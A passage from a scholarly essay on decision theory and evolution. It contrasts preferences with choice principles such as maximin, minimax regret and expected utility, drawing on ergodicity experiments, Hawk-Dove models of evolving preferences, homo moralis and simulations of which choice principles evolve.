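With all four acts available, act c falls 4 short of the best payoff if Joe plays l and matches it if he plays r. Its expected regret is therefore largest when l has its highest probability, 0.75, which gives 0.75 × 4 = 3. Without u, the best payoff against l drops from 5 to 3, so the largest expected regret of c falls to 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The largest expected regret of m stays at 3, because it occurs when Joe is certain to play r.

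Ida is therefore indifferent between u, m and c when all four acts are available, but she chooses c alone when u is unavailable. No preference order can represent this, because an order that ranks m and c equally still does so when u is removed. Galeazzi and Marti instead represent Ida by a choice function, which specifies the acts she would accept from each menu. A preference order is enough for maximin expected utility, which scores each act independently of the others.

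The example depends on a tie, and Ida might have chosen the act that disappears. A small change to the payoffs removes both features. If m yields 0.1 instead of 0 when Joe plays r, its largest regret with all four acts available is 2.9, and Ida chooses only m. If u then disappears, she switches to c, even though she would not have chosen u.

In the altered game, an observer who knows Ida's utilities can rule out two choice principles if she chooses m, without changing the menu. Nobody who maximises expected utility would choose m, whatever their belief, because a 60–40 mixture of u and c has a higher expected payoff in both states. Nobody who follows maximin expected utility would choose it either, because m's lowest expected payoff is higher than u's only if the chance of r could exceed 95%, and then m's lowest expected payoff is below 0.24, while c's payoff is never below 1.

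### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can reply that the payoffs are not Ida's utilities. Getting 1 when she could have got 5 may be a different outcome from getting 1 when she could have got at most 3. If so, removing u changes the outcomes of choosing c, and Ida has not reversed any preference. This reply uses the regret transformation again, this time to protect expected utility from contrary evidence.

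The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that unlimited redescription can make any behaviour fit expected utility theory. He thinks this is as it should be, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. Critics reply that this makes the theory trivial.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Without some limit on how finely we distinguish outcomes, even the requirement that preferences be transitive rules out no pattern of choices, because someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can always claim that A is a different outcome when C is the alternative.

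On Broome's principle, regret belongs in Ida's utility only if it is rational for her to care about payoffs she missed. It may be rational if missing them will make her miserable. This is harder to argue for a bird, since 4.5 units of food feed the same number of chicks whatever the other patch contained. But Broome's principle concerns what an agent could rationally care about, and evolution may have produced animals that care about other things, so we need evidence of what an animal responds to in order to explain what it does.

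An experiment could vary whether the bird finds out what the other patch yielded. A bird that dislikes discovering a missed meal should choose differently if it will never find out, while one that only uses possible shortfalls to compare its options should choose the same way in both cases. This would test whether the bird dislikes the discovery, but not whether it has a preference about the shortfall itself.

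The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Tradeoffs* that many people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum or spread, in a way that does not reduce to how they value particular outcomes. Expected utility theory rules this out. The maximin bird is an extreme case, because it cares about the minimum of a whole patch, which is not a feature of any one meal. To include this concern in the bird's utility, a theorist would have to describe a meal of 9 units as "9 units from a patch that might have yielded 4". Every outcome would then include the gamble that produced it, so no two different gambles would share an outcome, and we could not use how the bird valued one gamble to predict how it would value the next.

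According to Schwarz, Buchak rejects these global redescriptions, while Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin object to redescription of every kind. Schwarz's permissive view is reasonable if expected utility theory is meant to express what an agent wants. But it is too permissive for an observer trying to distinguish preferences from choice principles, because it lets a preference explain any result. Such an observer has to decide what may count as an outcome before seeing the choices.

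### Changing how wealth grows

Economists often assume that a person's utility for money doesn't depend on the setting in which the person gambles. One group of experiments tests this by changing how wealth grows.

Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to a player's wealth if it lands heads and removes 40% if it lands tails. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% per toss, but someone who keeps playing will lose about 5% per toss in the long run, because the geometric mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is about 0.95. A player who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible should therefore choose as if utility were logarithmic when gambles multiply wealth, and as if it were linear when they add or subtract fixed sums. Someone with a fixed utility function for wealth should instead show the same attitude to risk in both settings.

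Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, compared the two settings in 18 people, who gambled in a brain scanner in Copenhagen on two days. They started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and watched nine images change their balance. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner. On the other, each image multiplied the balance by a fixed factor between about 0.5 and 2. The order of the days was random, and nobody told the subjects how the days differed.

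After seeing each image at least 37 times, the subjects made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each with an even chance of producing either of two images. They didn't see the results. At the end of each day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random, applied the results to the balance, and paid out the total, up to 2,000 kroner.

To measure caution, the experimenters fitted the utility function

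u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η),

where x is wealth. It is linear when η is 0, and it becomes logarithmic as η approaches 1. Their best estimates for the group were 0.15 when wealth changed by addition and 1.15 when it changed by multiplication. The average increase per person was 1.001, with a 95% interval from 0.829 to 1.172, and every subject became more cautious. The growth-maximising model also predicted choices better than a fixed utility of this form, or a version of prospect theory, which values gains and losses separately.

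The raw choices support only half of this. On each day, linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in just 25 of the 312 choices. Subjects chose the logarithmic option in 72% of these when wealth multiplied and in 49% when it changed by addition, so they showed no clear leaning towards the linear option on the additive day. The evidence that they were close to linear that day comes mostly from the fitted model.

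The results count against a fixed utility, but they do not show that the subjects shared a growth-maximising choice principle. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, show that maximising growth is equivalent to maximising expected utility when the utility function suits the way wealth grows. We can therefore describe the subjects as following one rule on both days, or as maximising expected utility with a utility function that changed between the two days. Meder and colleagues use both descriptions, writing of utility functions that adapt to the setting and of a stable preference for growing wealth.

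Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that growth maximisation is always incompatible with expected utility theory. Their claim need not contradict the equivalence, which allows a different utility function for each way that wealth can grow. A growth maximiser violates expected utility theory if the theory requires a single utility function for all of them.

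### Criticism and replication

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, criticised a preliminary version of the experiment. They objected that the analysis applied expected utility to each gamble separately, although the subjects received only the final payout. They also pointed out that the subjects could not have worked out the odds of different final payouts. The subjects therefore faced ambiguity, which was greater when wealth multiplied because people find such growth harder to judge. If the subjects disliked ambiguity, they would have been more cautious on the day wealth multiplied, even if their utility for money stayed the same. Doctor and colleagues mention maximin expected utility as one model of such behaviour, so their alternative explanation relies on imprecise beliefs and a different choice principle.

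Applying expected utility to the final payout would not, on its own, allow the simplest fixed utilities to explain a change in risk-taking between the two days. Someone with linear utility for final wealth should be neutral towards risk on both days, and someone with logarithmic utility should be cautious on both. The limits on payouts could matter more. On the multiplicative day, a balance could rise past the 2,000-kroner ceiling but never fall below zero, so subjects who knew about the limits had more reason to avoid large gambles than on the other day, when the limits cut off both gains and losses.

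Doctor and colleagues also complained that the model left out probability weighting, the tendency to treat a probability as higher or lower than it is. Even with equal odds, someone who weights the better result below one half will look more risk-averse. This could bias the estimates on both days, though it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them.

They also question growth as a standard for good decisions. Suppose you have $10,000 and must go through three rounds. Process A multiplies your wealth by 0.001 every round, which leaves you with a tiny fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a one in 10,000 chance of multiplying it by 10^−200,000 instead. Process B has the lower average growth rate because the rare disaster is so extreme, yet it gives you a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Almost everyone would choose B, so few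 people can be growth maximisers in all circumstances.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the test with a new, preregistered design. They recruited 68 people and analysed data from 58, after excluding eight who had not learned the images well enough and two who did not meet the entry criteria. Subjects saw their wealth throughout, each of their 160 choices per session changed it immediately, and their payment was proportional to the final amount. These changes removed much of the ambiguity in the original experiment.

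The group estimates of η were 0.099 for addition (95% interval −0.075 to 0.271) and 1.062 for multiplication (0.655 to 1.463). All 58 people were more cautious when wealth multiplied. Still, people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be so in the other (correlation 0.44). The result is more convincing than the original, but it is not an independent replication, because the team included Oliver Hulme, who co-wrote the first study, and Ole Peters, who developed the theory. The team also continued to fit utility to one gamble at a time and to use controls to keep wealth within a range.

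A simpler rule could produce much the same choices. Suppose a subject ranks the nine images from 1 (worst) to 9 (best) and picks the gamble whose two images have the higher total rank. Meder and colleagues spaced the effects of their images evenly, by equal amounts on one day and equal ratios on the other, so the gamble with the higher total rank always had faster growth. Skjold and colleagues spaced theirs less evenly, but in both sessions the gamble with the higher total rank still had faster growth whenever the totals differed.

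Someone using this rule would appear to switch from linear to logarithmic utility without knowing anything about growth. The test of whether subjects had learned the images required only knowing their order. Skjold and colleagues ruled out some simple habits, such as staying with the same side of the screen after a win, but these are different from adding up ranks. An experiment with very unevenly spaced images could distinguish ranking from growth maximisation.

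Skjold and colleagues suggest that evolution has favoured the ability to adapt quickly to how wealth grows, rather than any particular set of utility functions. Their results show that people's attitudes to risk can change within minutes. But if people were only adding up ranks, they may have evolved a general habit of comparing options by rank that happened to suit both sessions.

An observer could also compare how rich agents become, but this test is slow. A growth maximiser is certain to end up richer than other agents only in the limit of infinitely many gambles, so *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) investigates whether an observer can identify a growth maximiser in a reasonable time.

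### Evidence about how agents choose

Process data, such as reaction times or records of what a subject looks at, can count against a rule even when the rule predicts the subject's choices correctly, because rules differ in the information they require. Maximin requires the worst result of each option but no probabilities. Minimax regret requires comparisons between options in the same state, and expected utility maximisation requires probabilities. Adding up ranks requires neither probabilities nor amounts. If a subject never looks at the probabilities in a task that displays them, they are probably not weighting results by probability.

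The wealth experiments have produced little evidence of this kind so far. Meder and colleagues recorded reaction times and brain activity but did not report them. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to answer quickly with people who did not. According to Skjold and colleagues, people were more cautious under multiplication only when they were short of time. This suggests that the change comes from a quick intuition rather than deliberate calculation, but the intuition could be about growth or about rank.

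Process data are less useful when two descriptions involve the same calculation. A bird that applies maximin to regret-based utilities and a bird that applies minimax regret to food both work out how far each yield falls short of the best available, then compare the largest shortfalls. Recordings of eye movements or brain activity could show that they do this, but not whether the shortfall belongs to a bird's preferences or to its choice principle.

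## Which preferences evolve if every agent uses the same choice principle?

Most models that address this question use the indirect evolutionary approach, which the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Agents inherit their preferences and meet, usually in pairs. They then play an equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy maximizes its own utility given the other's strategy, and their actions determine their fitness. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews three decades of this work.

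The approach is indirect because selection affects preferences only through the acts they lead to. In classical evolutionary game theory, agents inherit the acts themselves. The indirect approach also usually assumes that preferences change slowly enough for agents to reach an equilibrium before the mix of types shifts.

Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the idea to retaliation. Retaliating can't undo the original harm, but Güth found that mutants with an incentive to respond in kind can have greater reproductive success.

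### A visible preference for fighting

Suppose two players compete for a resource. Each can fight (Hawk) or give way (Dove), and their acts earn the following fitness.

| Own act | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 4 |
| Dove | 1 | 3 |

In a population of fitness maximisers, each agent's utility is its own fitness. When two of them meet, they cannot settle which one should yield, so they play the symmetric equilibrium, in which each plays Hawk half the time. Against a partner who does this, Hawk and Dove both earn 2 on average, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy.

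Now suppose that a mutant, the tough type, values its fitness plus a bonus of 2 whenever it plays Hawk. Hawk is then its best act whatever its partner does (2 against 1 if the partner plays Hawk, 6 against 3 if it plays Dove). If preferences are visible, a fitness maximiser that meets a tough type knows that its partner will play Hawk, so it plays Dove and gets a fitness of 1 instead of 0. When two tough types meet, both play Hawk and each gets a fitness of 0.

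| Fitness of | Meeting a fitness maximiser | Meeting a tough type |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness maximiser | 2 | 1 |
| Tough type | 4 | 0 |

A rare tough type earns almost 4 on average while the others earn 2, so it invades. When a share t of the population is tough, tough types earn 4(1 − t) and fitness maximisers earn 2 − t. These payoffs are equal at t = 2/3. Tough types do better than fitness maximisers below that share and worse above it, so the replicator dynamics settle there. Both types then earn 4/3 on average, down from the 2 that fitness maximisers earned before the tough types arrived.

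This calculation relies only on tough types always playing Hawk and on their partners knowing it. We could equally say that tough types care only about fitness and follow the rule of always playing Hawk. That rule is too narrow to be a choice principle, but maximax applies to any decision. It picks the act with the highest possible payoff, which here is also Hawk (4, against 3 for Dove). The agents in the final population could therefore differ only in their preferences or only in their choice principles. We attribute the difference to preferences only because every agent in the model is assumed to use the same choice principle.

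### Visible preferences and efficiency

The two-thirds mixture is stable only while no other types exist. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed every possible utility function over a game's outcomes. They proved that when preferences are visible, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give two players more fitness if both used it. In the Hawk-Dove game, the efficient outcome is for both to play Dove and earn 3.

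A mutant that is indifferent between all outcomes can upset the two-thirds mixture. Any act is a best reply for such a mutant, so in equilibrium it can play Hawk against both existing types and Dove with its own kind. Against the existing types it earns 4/3 on average, just as they do with one another. But two mutants earn 3 each when they meet, while a tough type earns 0 against a mutant and a fitness maximiser earns 1, so the mutants spread. The argument is more convincing as a proof that the mixture is fragile than as a prediction of what will replace it, because the mutant's preferences don't favour this pattern of play over any other.

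Some visible preferences can sustain the efficient outcome. For example, a type may be indifferent between its acts if its partner is certain to play Dove, but prefer Hawk if there is any chance that its partner will play Hawk. Two players of this type can both play Dove in equilibrium. A mutant that plays Hawk with any positive probability will face Hawk in return and earn less than 1, so no mutant can earn more than 3 against this type. Here too, the preference works like a conditional rule for playing the game.

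Preferences can have these effects only if others can read them reliably. The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* describe visible preferences as a form of commitment and point out that selection would favour mimics, which appear to have the committed preference but really want fitness. In the two-thirds mixture, a rare mimic of the tough type earns 4 against fitness maximisers, who give way to it, and 1 against real tough types, to whom it gives way. Its average is 2, compared with 4/3 for everyone else. As mimics spread, a tough appearance becomes a less reliable sign of how an agent will act, and fitness maximisers have less reason to give way. According to the slides, a full model would have to let both preferences and their signals evolve, and then "all bets are off".

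### Hidden preferences

If preferences are hidden, players can respond only to the mix of types in the population. Researchers usually assume that players know this mix and play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type's strategy maximises its own expected utility against a randomly drawn partner.

Suppose a fifth of the population is tough and nobody can tell who. Fitness maximisers then play Hawk 37.5% of the time, which brings the overall frequency of Hawk to one half. Both acts yield 2 at that frequency, so the two types do equally well. The same is true for any tough share up to one half. If more than half are tough, the fitness maximisers all play Dove and earn more than the tough types, so the tough share shrinks. Selection keeps the frequency of Hawk at one half but does not determine how many agents prefer to fight.

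If agents inherited their acts instead, the population would also settle at half Hawk and half Dove. Several general results follow this pattern:

- Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied finite populations in which more than two players may interact. An earlier version, also called *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reports that preferences for one's own fitness are globally stable in many environments when types are hidden. When types are visible and agents interact in subgroups, preferences that take account of others' payoffs can displace them.
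- Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, showed that with hidden preferences, selection leads to aggregate play that is a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. In other words, nobody could gain fitness by acting differently.
- Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that the stable outcomes under hidden preferences are exactly the neutrally stable strategies of classical evolutionary game theory.

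In a 2011 survey that Galeazzi and Franke quote, Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson concluded that the indirect approach with hidden preferences "leads to no new results". This is fair for behaviour in a single game, since the same acts evolve whether agents inherit preferences or acts. It leaves open whether inherited preferences would lead to different behaviour in a new game, where a utility function can guide an agent's choice in a way that a fixed act cannot.

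### Partly visible preferences

Real agents may recognise a partner's preferences only some of the time. If a fitness maximiser recognises them with probability p, a rare tough mutant earns 4 when its partner recognises its preferences and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2 + 2p. The mutant can therefore invade a population of fitness maximisers whenever p is above zero.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that most of their results survive small changes in the chance that agents see a partner's preferences. The exception concerns strict Nash equilibria, in which anyone who switched alone would do strictly worse. These are stable when preferences are hidden, but some become unstable once there is any chance of seeing a partner's preferences. In the unstable ones, everyone plays an act that is safer when the partner might do anything, although they would all earn more by switching together.

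Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on how much players learn when they observe their partner. Dekel and colleagues assumed that players rarely learn anything about their partner, but learn everything when they do. If players instead receive an almost uninformative signal, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often the signal arrives. A weak signal barely changes what a player expects its partner to do, and in a strict equilibrium such a small change does not make another action better. Pardo's result does not show that fitness maximisers are stable in the Hawk-Dove game, because the half-and-half mixture there is not a strict equilibrium.

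### When like meets like

In the models so far, every agent is equally likely to meet any other. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) drops this assumption but keeps preferences hidden. Agents often deal with relatives, neighbours or former schoolmates, who are more likely than strangers to have inherited or learned the same preferences.

The index of assortativity σ measures this tendency. It is the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a mutant meets a resident, as mutants become very rare. It is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if each type meets only itself. If children inherit their type from either parent with equal chance, the index is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. It is lower if children sometimes copy other adults. For full siblings, it falls to 0.32 (half of 0.8²) if each independently takes after a parent with probability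 0.8 and otherwise copies a random adult.

Let π(x, y) be the fitness of an agent that plays strategy x against strategy y. If residents play x, they earn π(x, x) when mutants are rare. A mutant that plays z meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so it earns

(1 − σ) · π(z, x) + σ · π(z, z).

A resident strategy can keep mutants out only if no z makes this greater than π(x, x). Residents will play such a strategy if they choose the z that maximises this expression, so Alger and Weibull looked at agents that have a utility of the same form,

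u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where x is the agent's own strategy and y is its partner's. They call such an agent *homo moralis* and call κ its degree of morality. The first term is the agent's own fitness, and the second is the fitness it would have if its partner played the same strategy. If κ is 0 the agent is a fitness maximiser, and if κ is 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

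Their main result is that selection favours the degree of morality, κ, that equals the index of assortativity, σ. If *homo moralis* with κ = σ has only one best reply to each strategy it could play in equilibrium with its own kind, it is evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently as a rare mutant. Conversely, suppose the set of possible types includes, for each strategy, a type that always plays it. Then any type with a unique equilibrium strategy among its own kind is unstable if *homo moralis* with κ = σ would not play that strategy in equilibrium.

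The theorem applies to pairs drawn from a large population. Agents must know the mix of types but not their partner's type, and they can't choose their partners. Utilities must be continuous. The game must be symmetric, or each agent must be equally likely to occupy either role.

In the Hawk-Dove game, *homo moralis* agents with κ below 1/2 play Hawk with probability (1 − 2κ) / (2 + 2κ) in equilibrium with one another, and those with a higher κ always play Dove. The preferences that selection favours therefore lead to the following behaviour.

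| Partners | σ | Chance of playing Hawk | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who meet at random | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Half-siblings | 1/4 | 0.2 | 2.72 |
| Full siblings | 1/2 | 0 | 3 |

Siblings always play Dove because a mutant that always played Hawk would average 2, while the residents earn 3. The mutant would meet another Hawk half the time and earn 0, and a Dove the other half and earn 4.

### What kind of preference is this?

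*Homo moralis* differs from an altruist, who adds some share of its partner's fitness to its own. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If everyone else always chooses B, an altruist who values both players' fitness equally also chooses B, because a total of 2 is better than nothing. *Homo moralis* with κ = 1 chooses A, because A would be best if both players chose it. Its partner still chooses B, so both earn nothing.

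*Homo moralis* can also strictly prefer randomising between two acts to playing either one for certain. Consider an agent with κ = 1/4 whose partner plays Hawk 20% of the time. The agent values playing Dove for certain at 2.70 and Hawk for certain at 2.40. An expected utility maximiser with these values would value playing Hawk 20% of the time at their weighted average, 2.64, but *Homo moralis* values it at 2.72. Alger and Weibull (2012), in an earlier version of *Homo Moralis*, note that such preferences generally violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

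In this model, all agents choose the strategy with the highest utility. This principle is broader than expected utility maximisation because a strategy's utility can depend on the strategy as a whole as well as on the outcomes it might produce.

The utility of *homo moralis* equals the fitness an agent would expect if it thought its partner would copy its strategy with probability κ and play y otherwise. We can therefore describe the same agent either as caring about morality or as wanting only fitness and reasoning as if its partner might copy its choice. The second description is close to Kantian optimisation, in which each player asks what would be best if everyone acted alike. The theorem concerns only the strategies that agents play, so it gives no reason to prefer either description.

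Selection in a single game also does not favour *homo moralis* over types that behave the same way. Siblings who always play Dove earn as much as siblings with κ = 1/2, which is why the theorem is limited to stability against types that behave differently. Alger and Weibull find that, when best replies are unique, evolving preferences under these conditions leads to the same behaviour as evolving strategies. As far as behaviour is concerned, Robson and Samuelson's judgement therefore also holds under assortative matching.

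The formula gives a single preference that suits many games, which a fixed act cannot do. The favoured degree of morality, κ, depends on who meets whom and not on the payoffs. Someone who deals with siblings at home and strangers at a market should therefore have a high degree of morality at home and a low one at the market. In games where an agent's fitness doesn't depend on what its partner does, every degree of morality leads to the same choice as fitness maximisation.

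### Local competition and complexity

Relatives who live near one another also compete for the same places to breed. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) models a population living on many small patches, each with room for N adults. Some offspring stay and others migrate, and they compete for places left by adults that die.

They found no simple utility function that describes the evolved behaviour in general. A mutation that changes an agent's reproduction also changes how many relatives will later share its patch, so the chance of meeting a fellow mutant depends on the mutation itself. The problem disappears if selection is weak, because the chance of relatives sharing a patch can then be calculated as though every type had the same fitness. If one adult per patch dies at a time and a share m of offspring migrate, the relatedness of two neighbours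 is

(1 − m) / (1 − m + Nm).

Relatedness is about 0.47 for patches of ten adults when a tenth of offspring migrate. Agents then behave as if they valued their own payoff, the payoff they would get if everyone in their group acted as they do, and doing better than their neighbours. The last reduces the cooperation that relatedness would otherwise favour, because a neighbour's surviving offspring take places that an agent's own offspring could have had.

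All of these models assume that agents maximise some utility. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* offers a reason why selection might produce such agents. A rule of thumb may demand little of the brain in any one situation, but an agent that meets many situations needs many rules. If their combined demands are high enough, selection could favour agents that consistently optimise one utility function, which may take account of others. The argument depends on how much each additional rule demands of the brain compared with general optimisation, which is an empirical question.

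Evidence about the brain could also give "utility" a meaning beyond the acts it predicts. Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, which Cambridge University Press announced for about September 2026, examines neuroscientific evidence for interpreting utility as a measurable quantity or as pleasure. If a tough type's brain registered a reward from the act of fighting, that would be some reason to describe the type as preferring to fight.

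### How the results depend on the shared rule

The standard results on hidden preferences assume that agents have correct beliefs about the population and choose the best reply to those beliefs. A different choice rule can change which preferences survive. For example, Galeazzi and Franke found that when all agents follow maximin and treat every belief about their partner as possible, a preference for low regret displaces a preference for fitness.

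In the Hawk-Dove game, a tough mutant can invade a population that values only fitness, even when preferences are hidden. Suppose everyone follows maximin and thinks their partner might play either action. Agents that value only their fitness play Dove, because its worst result is 1 while Hawk's is 0, and they earn 3 with one another. The tough mutant's bonus raises Hawk's worst value to 2, so it plays Hawk and earns 4 against them.

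The share of tough agents grows until they make up half the population and everyone earns 2. If agents instead choose best replies to correct beliefs, tough mutants gain no advantage when preferences are hidden, and a population that values only fitness can persist without them. Both populations play Hawk half the time.

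## Which choice principles evolve if every agent wants fitness?

To study the evolution of choice principles on their own, theorists set every agent's utility equal to its own fitness and let only the principle vary. A single recurring game is often not enough, because two principles that lead to the same act in that game earn the same fitness. *The ecological rationality of decision criteria* (Galeazzi and Galeazzi, 2020) illustrates the problem with a Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game.

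| Game | Own act | Fitness if partner plays I | Fitness if partner plays II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | I | 1 | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | II | 0 | 2 |
| Coordination game | I | 1 | 1 |
| Coordination game | II | 0 | 3 |

Suppose some agents assume even odds and maximise expected utility, while the rest follow maximin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both types choose act I, which has the higher average payoff (2 against 1) and the better worst case (1 against 0). In the coordination game, the even-odds agents choose II, which has the higher average payoff (1.5 against 1), and the maximin agents choose I, which has the better worst case (1 against 0). Selection can favour one type over the other only if the population plays the coordination game.

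Which type then spreads depends on how common each one is. In the coordination game, an even-odds agent earns 3 when paired with another even-odds agent and 0 when paired with a maximin agent, while a maximin agent always earns 1. If x is the share of even-odds agents, they earn 3x on average, which is more than 1 when x is above one third. They therefore take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it.

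These two games still can't distinguish maximin from a rule of always choosing I, so Galeazzi and Galeazzi use a multigame environment. They expect more varied games to make the environment less biased for or against any one principle.

### Random games with two acts

In *Smart Representations*, Galeazzi and Franke generated 100,000 symmetric two-by-two games with random payoffs. Agents that ruled out no belief about their partner earned an average fitness of about 6.66 if they minimised their largest regret and about 6.49 if they followed maximin. This small difference can compound under selection. If offspring numbers are proportional to fitness, the ratio of regret minimisers to maximin agents grows by 2.6% per generation, and regret minimisers that start as one agent in a thousand become the majority after about 270 generations.

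Galeazzi and Franke also proved that regret minimisers do better than maximin agents whichever of the two types they meet. This is because the simulation draws every payoff independently from the same distribution, so each game is as likely as the same game with its two columns of payoffs swapped. Neither principle depends on the order of the columns, so every agent chooses the same act in both games. Averaged over the two games, an agent therefore earns the mean of its act's two payoffs, whoever its partner is. With two acts, minimax regret selects the act with the higher mean, but maximin sometimes doesn't.

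In the mirror image of the coordination game, act II earns 3 if the partner plays I and 0 if the partner plays II. In both games, regret minimisers choose II and maximin agents choose I. Regret minimisers earn 3 in the coordination game and 0 in its mirror image when paired with each other, and 0 and 3 when paired with a maximin agent. Either way they average 1.5, while maximin agents earn 1.

The result depends on this balance between games. If the population plays only the coordination game, whichever type is common enough at the start drives out the other. If it plays only the mirror image, which has the structure of Hawk-Dove, the two types coexist and regret minimisers settle at two thirds of the population. Minimax regret wins from every starting point only if each game makes up more than a third of all encounters. Random payoffs guarantee that the two games are equally common, but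 they would not be in a species whose interactions are mostly of one kind.

### Games with more acts

The ranking changed when Galeazzi and Franke allowed games with up to ten acts. Agents with a precise belief then did better than agents that ruled nothing out and minimised their largest regret.

The symmetry also explains this result. With independent random payoffs, every ordering of the columns is equally likely, so an agent's long-run fitness is again the average of the payoffs in the row it chooses. An expected utility maximiser that assumes even odds picks the row with the highest average. No principle that ignores the order of the columns can do better in such games, however many acts they have. Minimax regret picks the same row when there are two acts, but often picks a different one when there are three or more.

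This advantage comes from assuming even odds, which happens to be correct for the simulated games. It doesn't show that precise beliefs are generally better than imprecise ones. An agent with precise but wrong beliefs, such as one that always expected its partner to play the first act, would have no such guarantee.

Because of the regret transformation, the 2017 simulations also leave open whether a preference or a principle has evolved. In *Smart Representations*, all agents follow maximin and regret is a preference, so selection in two-act games favours agents that want something other than fitness. Galeazzi and Galeazzi instead assume that all agents want fitness and treat regret minimisation as a choice principle.

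### Agents with partial information

Galeazzi and Galeazzi compared four choice principles among agents that can rule out some beliefs about their partner: maximising expected utility, maximin expected utility, minimising realization-regret (which they call linear regret), and minimising distribution-regret (nonlinear regret).

Each round of the simulation has four steps:

1. It draws the payoffs of a symmetric game with n acts, using whole numbers from 0 to v.
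2. It draws m probability distributions over the partner's acts, and all agents share this belief set.
3. Each type chooses an act. The expected utility maximiser first averages the m distributions into a single belief.
4. Every type plays every other type and its own, and the simulation records their fitness.

All types share the same belief set, so none can do better just because it has better information. Galeazzi and Galeazzi tried games with 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 15 acts, belief sets with 2, 3 and 7 distributions, and maximum payoffs of 50 and 100. They ran each of the 42 combinations ten times, with 10,000 games per run. One run with three acts, seven distributions and payoffs up to 50 gave the following averages.

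| Agent's principle | Partner: realization-regret | Partner: distribution-regret | Partner: maximin expected utility | Partner: expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realization-regret | 32.23 | 32.26 | 32.25 | 32.27 |
| Distribution-regret | 32.23 | 32.18 | 32.20 | 32.15 |
| Maximin expected utility | 31.79 | 31.77 | 31.85 | 31.77 |
| Expected utility | 32.36 | 32.30 | 32.38 | 32.29 |

Here expected utility maximisers earned the most with every partner, so expected utility maximisation was the only evolutionarily stable principle. The next table shows how many of ten runs had this result with payoffs up to 50.

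| Acts in the game | Belief set of 2 distributions | Belief set of 3 distributions | Belief set of 7 distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Expected utility maximisation did best when there were many acts, and more reliably so when the belief set was larger. In games with two acts, agents that minimised realization-regret earned slightly more than expected utility maximisers, although the difference was rarely statistically significant. When the belief set had two distributions, maximin expected utility was the worst of the four principles at every number of acts, though the difference was significant only with two acts. The only principle it beat was distribution-regret, in some large games with seven distributions.

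The same symmetry holds here. If we shuffle the columns of a game and relabel the distributions in the belief set to match, every type still chooses the same act. The simulation is equally likely to produce each such shuffle, so each type earns, on average, the mean payoff of the row it picks, whatever its partner's principle. As a result, each type's fitness in the sample run varies by only about 0.1 from one partner to another.

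The best belief for an agent in these games is again even odds, and its randomly drawn belief set can only mislead it. The average of many random distributions is usually closer to even odds than the average of a few, which helps to explain why expected utility maximisers gain from larger sets. It also explains why their fitness peaks at five acts when the set contains seven distributions. More acts give an agent more to choose from but make the row averages more alike, and an agent that assumes exactly even odds does best with about five.

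With two acts, the symmetry also explains the success of realization-regret. If the belief set puts the chance of the partner's first act between l and h, an agent that minimises realization-regret chooses as if that chance were h/(1 + h − l). The distance of this number from one half is

|h + l − 1| / [2(1 + h − l)].

If the set has two distributions, an expected utility maximiser uses the midpoint of the interval, which is 1 + h − l times as far from one half as the number realization-regret uses. For a range from 0.6 to 0.8, the midpoint is 0.7 and the realization-regret number is 0.667. Realization-regret thus moves the agent towards even odds, which is an improvement in these games. Its advantage over expected utility with two acts and two distributions is therefore real, although it was too small to reach statistical significance in the simulations.

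### Good and bad beliefs

Galeazzi and Galeazzi also simulated decisions without a partner, in which the outcome depends on a random state, to control how accurate the agents' beliefs were. They called beliefs good if the true distribution over states is in the belief set or is a mixture of distributions in it, and bad otherwise.

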